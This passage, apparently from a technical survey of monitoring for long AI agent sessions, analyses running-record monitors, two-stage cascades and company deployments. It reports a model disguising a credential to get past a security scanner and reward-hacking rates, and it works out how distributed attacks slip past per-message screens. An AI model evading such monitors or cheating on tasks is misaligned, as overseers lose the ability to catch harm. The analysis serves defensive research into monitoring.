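Another repair is to subtract what a random detector would score. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives the general formula, where $V$ is the measured score, $E[V_{\text{rand}}]$ the average score of a random detector and $V_{\max}$ the best possible score:

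$$\text{adjusted score}=\frac{V-E[V_{\text{rand}}]}{V_{\max}-E[V_{\text{rand}}]}$$

If a monitor catches 80% of harmful 1,000-message sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of messages, a monitor that flags 0.1% of messages at random would catch 63% of those sessions. The adjusted catch rate is $(0.80-0.63)/(1-0.63)$, or about 0.46.

Lyu tested whether newer scoring methods had solved the problem, using six collections of time series. They largely had when a random detector got only one attempt. Under every method, it reached 90% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the series. But when Lyu reported the best of several random attempts, some methods failed again. Affiliation-F1 could be beaten this way on over a quarter of the series after three attempts and on 98% after 41. Methods based on precision and catch rate were much less vulnerable. A developer who tries dozens of prompts,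 thresholds and combining rules on one small test set and reports the best result takes a similar risk.

### How agent sessions differ

The arithmetic of repeated checks, limited memory and scoring applies unchanged to agents, because it depends only on when a monitor raises flags. Methods for learning normal behaviour are harder to transfer.

Sendmail's normal behaviour fits into 1,318 short sequences because a program repeats itself. Agent messages are varied language and code, so nearly every 500-token message is new, and a detector that flagged anything unfamiliar would flag nearly all of them. An agent's tool names form a much smaller vocabulary. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns the normal order of tool calls from network logs and flags departures from it. It also records each tool's input and output, which matters because the same shell tool can run the tests or delete a database.

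Normal behaviour also shifts from task to task. Hofmeyr and colleagues chose to monitor system programs instead of people because people do a wider range of things and change their habits. An agent that migrates a database in the morning and writes a sales report in the afternoon is more like a person in this respect. Even for one printing program on the same operating system, the databases of normal sequences from MIT and the University of New Mexico had only 141 sequences in common in one comparison, 40% of one database and 29% of the other.

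Anomaly detection can also flag harmless behaviour, such as an agent finding a clever new solution, and miss harmful behaviour that is common. In the reward-hacking tests that Faisal reported, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, so a detector that learned normal behaviour from those runs would treat cheating as normal. Hofmeyr and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem, since any attack during data collection would have entered their database of normal behaviour.

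Labelled examples are also scarce. *TrajAD* (2026), which trains a language model to find the step where an agent's work goes wrong, notes a lack of datasets that contrast normal and abnormal trajectories. The paper builds its own by altering a step in a correct trajectory and completing the run from there. General-purpose models had difficulty recognising these faulty runs, and the trained model did better. Training and testing on faults made the same way may exaggerate that advantage, as with Han and colleagues' constructed plans.

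Other detectors need information that an operator may not have. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that TraceAegis reaches an F1 above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for each scenario. MindGuard, which looks for malicious instructions hidden in tool descriptions, has an average precision of 94% to 99%, but it needs the model's internal attention weights, which companies that use a commercial model through its provider usually can't see.

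F1 also depends on the base rate, because it includes precision. A monitor that catches 94% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.94 if half of the sessions are harmful, but only 0.24 if 1% are.

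## Running records and two-stage monitors

A monitor that rereads the session so far at every message doesn't lose earlier messages as a fixed window does, but it reads the same text hundreds of times. Two common designs reduce this computation. In one, the monitor keeps a short record of the session and reads only that record and the new message. In the other, a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more.

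### What re-reading costs

Suppose a monitor reads the session so far at $m$ evenly spaced points. It reads the first stretch $m$ times and the last stretch once, which comes to $(m+1)/2$ times the length of the session. With caching, the discount for text that the provider has already processed, each token costs the full price once and a tenth of it at every later reading. The total is then equal to the price of reading the session

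$$1+\frac{m-1}{20}$$

times without caching. These are the figures for the billing migration, with its 1,000 messages of 500 tokens.

| What the monitor reads | Readings | Tokens read | Full-price equivalent with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | 1,000 | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Everything so far, after every message | 1,000 | 250 million | 25 million |
| Everything so far, every 50 messages | 20 | 5.3 million | 1.0 million |
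| The complete session, once at the end | 1 | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| A 1,000-token record and the new message | 1,000 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |

Reading the whole trajectory once at the end takes no more tokens than scoring every message alone, and may well take fewer, because a per-message monitor also has to read its instructions each time. With 2,000 tokens of instructions, the per-message monitor would read 2.5 million tokens.

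With caching, twenty readings cost about twice as much as one, but a harmful action can be 49 messages old before the monitor reads it.

Caching works only while the start of the text stays the same. A transcript can grow at the end, but a change near the beginning forces the provider to process everything after it again. A sliding window drops its oldest message at every step, so it gets almost no benefit from caching. Providers also delete cached text after a while, so the next monitor call may cost full price again after the agent has waited an hour for a test run.

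Probes avoid the problem because the agent's own model has already processed the history. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. But only operators with access to the agent model's activations can use a probe.

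### Carrying a record forward

A monitor with a running record updates the record $r$ at each message $x_t$ and computes its score from the record alone:

$$r_t=U(r_{t-1},x_t),\qquad \text{score}_t=g(r_t)$$

With a running record, the total computation grows in proportion to session length instead of its square. CUSUM and the exponential moving average are running records that hold a single number. A single suspicion score doesn't help in the example of the two storage folders, but a record containing "customer records went to folder A" would let the monitor detect the harm when the agent made folder A public.

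Providers usually charge several times as much for text a model writes as for text it reads, so keeping a written record can be expensive. A monitor that rewrote a 1,000-token record after every message would write a million tokens over 1,000 messages. Adding a line only when something relevant happens is much cheaper.

### TRACES

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, trained a monitor whose record is a list of numbers. An observer, which is a second language model, reads the agent's steps, and the monitor takes the observer's internal activations at each step. A small network compares the activations with a set of learned patterns, eight of them in the version built on Llama-3.1-8B. The description $x_t$ of the step combines the activations with the strength of each pattern. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network that learns how much of its old record to keep, then updates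 the record:

$$r_t=\mathrm{GRU}(r_{t-1},\;x_t,\;x_t-x_{t-1})$$

The monitor uses the difference $x_t-x_{t-1}$ because a change in behaviour between steps can be more informative than either step alone. A final layer converts $r_t$ into the probability that the session will turn out unsafe, and the monitor issues a warning when this probability exceeds a threshold.

The training data label only whole sessions as safe or unsafe. Training pushes the score down at every step of a safe session. In an unsafe session, it pushes the score up weakly at first and more strongly towards the end, because early steps may contain no evidence that the session is unsafe.

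Li and colleagues tested the monitor on ATBench, a set of synthetic agent sessions. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 99 unsafe and 101 safe sessions, and the false-positive rates in the table follow from the published accuracy, recall and precision. The last column gives an AUC-like measure of how well the scores separate unsafe from safe sessions before the sessions end.

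| Version | Unsafe flagged at the end | Safe flagged at the end | Unsafe warned early | Safe warned early | Early separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 92% | 21% | 41% | 13% | 0.78 |
| No memory, steps scored separately | 62% | 8% | 23% | 1% | 0.76 |
| All steps of unsafe sessions labelled unsafe | 96% | 35% | 87% | 65% | 0.74 |

Memory raises early warnings from 23% to 41% of unsafe sessions, but it also raises early false alarms from 1% to 13%. Early separation hardly changes, from 0.76 to 0.78, so most of the gain in early warnings could come from a more lenient threshold. The benefit of memory is clearer at the end of the session, where informedness is 0.71 with it and 0.54 without.

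AgentDoG, a guard model also built on Llama-3.1-8B, caught 74% of the unsafe sessions and flagged 9% of the safe ones. Its early separation was only 0.63, but it warned early in more of the unsafe sessions (55%). TRACES had an advantage because it was trained on other sessions from the same benchmark.

At a false-positive rate of 21%, only about 4% of the flags would be correct if 1 session in 100 were unsafe.

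Another doubt is that two of the learned patterns are common in long sessions where nothing is wrong. When Li and colleagues looked at the steps that most strongly activated each pattern, the one most closely linked to unsafe sessions was an agent that gets irrelevant web pages and continues its analysis anyway. Another was repeated useless tool output followed by retries, and the billing migration has plenty of failed commands. ATBench sessions average about nine turns, according to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, so these tests can't show how the record behaves after hundreds of retries.

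### THRD

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use a record that people can read. THRD protects chatbots from attackers who work towards a forbidden answer over several turns, and it needs no training. At turn $i$, one prompt rates the user's latest message from 1 to 5, giving $R_i$. Two further judgements come from the previous turn. One says whether the conversation so far showed malicious intent, and the other whether the chatbot's last answer might help an attacker. Each counts as $\gamma$ if the verdict is bad and 0 otherwise. With $J_h$ for the history and $J_r$ for the answer, the risk score is

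$$F_i=R_i+\left(1-\frac{R_i-1}{4}\right)\sqrt{\alpha J_h^2+\beta J_r^2}$$

The bracket gives the history full weight when the latest message looks harmless and no weight when the message scores 5. For example, with illustrative values of $\gamma=2$ and $\alpha=\beta=1$, if only the history looked malicious, a message rated 2 gets a score of $2+0.75\times 2=3.5$.

The score also gets a fixed penalty if it has not fallen over the last three turns. Ma and colleagues describe this as a response to rising risk, but the formula also applies it when the three scores are equal, so a calm conversation with constant scores would be penalised from the third turn on.

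THRD doesn't save much reading, because the history prompt still analyses the whole conversation. How much it helps depends on the attack. In X-Teaming, several language models plan an attack together and revise it as they go. On one set of harmful requests, X-Teaming succeeded every time against an unprotected Qwen2.5-7B. PROACT, a defence applied to each turn separately, lowered the success rate to 63.5%, and THRD lowered it to 4%. Against Tempest, another multi-turn attack, the success rate was 2.6% with PROACT and 2.1% with THRD, so the history made almost no difference.

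With THRD, Qwen2.5-7B refused 12.4% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 9.6% without a defence. Most of these false alarms came from the score for the latest message, which reacted to words such as "kill" in "kill the process", rather than from the rule that combines the scores.

Once THRD refuses one message, it refuses every later message. Ma and colleagues chose this rule so that an attacker who has been caught can't keep trying new wordings. In a long session the rule would do serious harm, because one mistaken refusal would block all the remaining turns. If the monitor wrongly refused 0.1% of turns, the rule would raise a user's average loss in a 1,000-turn session from 0.1% of turns to 37%.

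### What a record loses or gets wrong

A running record is written before anyone knows which details will matter. In the billing migration, a sensible record of message 460 might say "created image folder" and leave out that the folder is public. When the agent sends the customer records there at message 930, the monitor can't tell from its running record that the folder is public. The ledger and extract-and-evaluate methods avoid this problem because they go back to the full history before choosing what to keep.

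*Stateful Guardrails* compares monitoring from a running record with monitoring from the full text. Its record tracks how far a conversation has drifted from its opening topic, how much sensitive information has come up, and whether the chatbot has become less likely to refuse. On 972 conversations with three user turns each, the monitor using this record had an AUC of 0.919. The guard model Qwen3Guard, which read the full transcripts, reached 0.997, but another guard model, Llama Guard 3, reached only 0.695 with the same access. The record-based monitor was trained only on synthetic conversations, while people wrote the attacks in this test, so the gap to Qwen3Guard may be partly due to training.

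In one part of the test set used in the same work, the record's measure of accumulated information gave harmless conversations higher scores than attacks. The measure counts names of people and places. The attacks asked about fictional people, while the harmless conversations asked about historical figures such as Marie Curie, and the software recognised more names in the harmless conversations.

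A mistake in a record can also affect every later score. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. When one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. If a monitor writes "user approved overwriting history" in its record and bases later scores on that record, it loses the chance to correct the mistake by re-reading the conversation.

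### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade is a chain of monitors in which a cheap first stage sees everything and a stronger second stage sees only what the first passes on. Let $c_1$ and $f_1$ be the shares of harmful and harmless cases that the first stage passes on, and $c_2$ and $f_2$ the shares of the passed-on cases that the second stage flags. The combined catch rate and false-positive rate are

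$$C=c_1c_2,\qquad F=f_1f_2$$

If the base rate is $b$ and the stages cost $k_1$ and $k_2$ per case, the average cost is

$$k_1+\bigl(b\,c_1+(1-b)f_1\bigr)k_2$$

When harm is rare, $f_1$ determines nearly all of the second stage's workload. The first stage can have many false positives, because each leads to a second reading instead of an interruption, but it must have few misses. Since $c_2$ is at most 1, the combined catch rate can never exceed $c_1$, however good the second stage is.

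The rates $c_2$ and $f_2$ also differ from the second stage's rates on ordinary traffic, because the second stage gets only the cases that the first stage flagged. If two monitors each wrongly flag 5% of harmless cases, both will flag the same harmless case 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent, but 5% of the time if they make the same errors.

Auto mode is a cascade of this kind. Its first stage outputs yes or no without reasoning, and its second stage receives the same text and reasons before it outputs an answer. The two stages' prompts differ only in the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse nearly all of the cached text. Anthropic published the error rates for each stage.

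| | Harmless calls flagged | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

By these figures, the second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless calls it received, but it also cleared 11% of the overeager actions it received, which more than doubled the misses. The two stages together missed 17% of overeager actions, including 6.6% that the first stage never passed on. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate for both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

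### Harm that the first stage never passes on

The limit $C\le c_1$ is most serious for distributed attacks. In the folder example, an ideal per-message screen gives harmful and harmless sessions the same scores, so it forwards the same share of each to the second stage. If it forwards 5% of sessions and the second stage catches 90% of the attacks it receives, the cascade catches only 4.5% of these attacks.

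An operator can also pick some sessions at random and have the second stage read them in full. If a share $a$ of the sessions that the screen did not pass on gets a full reading, and the second stage is equally good at both kinds, then

$$C=c_2\,\bigl(c_1+a(1-c_1)\bigr)$$

Setting $a$ to 5% raises the catch rate for the folder attack from 4.5% to 8.8%. With one such attack a day among 10,000 sessions, the operator would first catch one after 11 days on average instead of 22. A second stage that wrongly flags 5% of the harmless sessions it reads would raise about 49 false alarms a day. Random readings therefore work well for discovering that a type of attack exists but poorly for stopping it, because the operator would have to read 56% of all sessions in full to catch half of these attacks.

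False flags can have a similar effect. If one suspicious message sends the session so far to the second stage, a long session is likely to get a full reading by accident. In the billing migration, a reading helps only if it comes at or after message 930, when the last piece is in place. A screen that flags 0.1% of harmless messages has a 7% chance of triggering a reading in the last 71 messages. If it flags 8.5%, the chance is over 99%.

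A more reliable solution would be to also read every session in full once, when it ends. As the cost table shows, this uses no more tokens than screening every message with the same model, so an operator who can afford the screen can probably afford the full reading as well. No session would then depend on the screen alone, though the screen is still necessary for stopping single harmful actions in time.

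### Production cascades at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a cascade for chatbot exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues first put a small classifier in front of the exchange classifier. The small classifier used about a third as much compute and passed on about 10% of traffic. By the formula for a cascade's compute, the system should use $\tfrac13+0.1$, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage should account for 77% of that, which is also the share Cunningham and colleagues report. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the earlier exchange classifier, but a factor of three came from a more efficient second stage.

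Most of the remaining cost was in the first stage, so they replaced it with a probe. In a month of tests on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. The system then judged each of these by a weighted average of the two scores, and flagged 0.05% of traffic. The new system cost an eighth as much as the earlier cascade.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its 2025 system. The improvement looks smaller when the final system is compared with the intermediate versions. The older pair of separate classifiers, as rebuilt for this study, refused 0.073% of traffic, and the cascade with the small classifier refused 0.036%. The final system therefore refuses slightly more than the version before it, in exchange for using less compute. All these rates include correct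 refusals, so they are upper limits on the share of traffic refused by mistake.

On the past attacks also used to test the probe's smoothing, the probe and the small classifier together caught more than the small classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation. Averaging their scores can work better than using either score alone because they make different mistakes. The limit on $C$ still holds, since the cascade misses any attack that the probe doesn't flag. The probe's scores also agreed less with the second classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which makes the probe a better complement to the second classifier.

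Kramár and colleagues combined their Gemini probe with a language model in a slightly different way, using two thresholds. The cascade passes inputs that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends those in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the probe flags a share $u$ of attacks directly and sends on a share $v$, of which the language model catches a fraction $c_2$, the cascade's catch rate is $u+vc_2$. The language model can also correct the probe's uncertain flags, but it cannot catch an attack that the probe confidently rates as harmless.

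A cascade that consulted Flash on about 8% of inputs had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. This error is a weighted average that counts a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. In one setting, the cascade did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

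The two stages have different weaknesses, which may explain why the combination works.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in very long prompts, missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns, missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks disguised as stories, missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations, flagged | 19.7% | 11.5% |

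The third row matters most for distributed harm because the probe misses about twice as many attacks that build up over several turns, and Flash can recover only those scored between the two thresholds. The figures in the last row are consistent with 12 and 7 false flags among 61 conversations, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How companies monitor their own agents

In 2026, OpenAI paused access to a model built for very long tasks after it got around several restrictions during internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case in which a security scanner stopped the model from using a login credential, and the model disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it. OpenAI concluded that checking single actions was not enough and added a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause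 a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue, so a false alarm interrupts the session only briefly.

OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning the model in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but it gives no rates. Because the test used known incidents, it shows little about new kinds of misbehaviour or about false alarms, although OpenAI says it has kept adjusting the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

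A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader cascade. Probes score every token the model writes and pass suspicious activity to increasingly expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. This response time is short enough to limit a slow intrusion, though far too long to stop a single harmful command.

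The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Probes use almost no computing power, so nearly all of this probably goes to the later stages. OpenAI requires the system for training and tests with tools on its more capable models, and for all tool use by its Astra model. The August publication contains no false-positive or catch rates.

By October, the system had four automated layers, followed by a human response. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. These audits can reveal cases the probes miss, but only if they don't start from the probes' flags.

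Anthropic uses auto mode for all of its internal work with Claude Code. For a coding study, it hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level. This is rare evidence on how a deployed monitor performs at different session lengths. But each command was dangerous by itself, and 50 requests is a fairly short session, so the result is weak evidence about distributed attacks or sessions with a thousand messages.

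In a second test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier. The main improvement was giving it more information about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, which is the kind of information the billing example depends on.

Auto mode also combines two views when an agent delegates work. It checks the instruction when the lead agent hands over a task, because the instruction would look like a user request inside the sub-agent's session. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reads its full action history. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results instead of withholding them, because the actions have already run.
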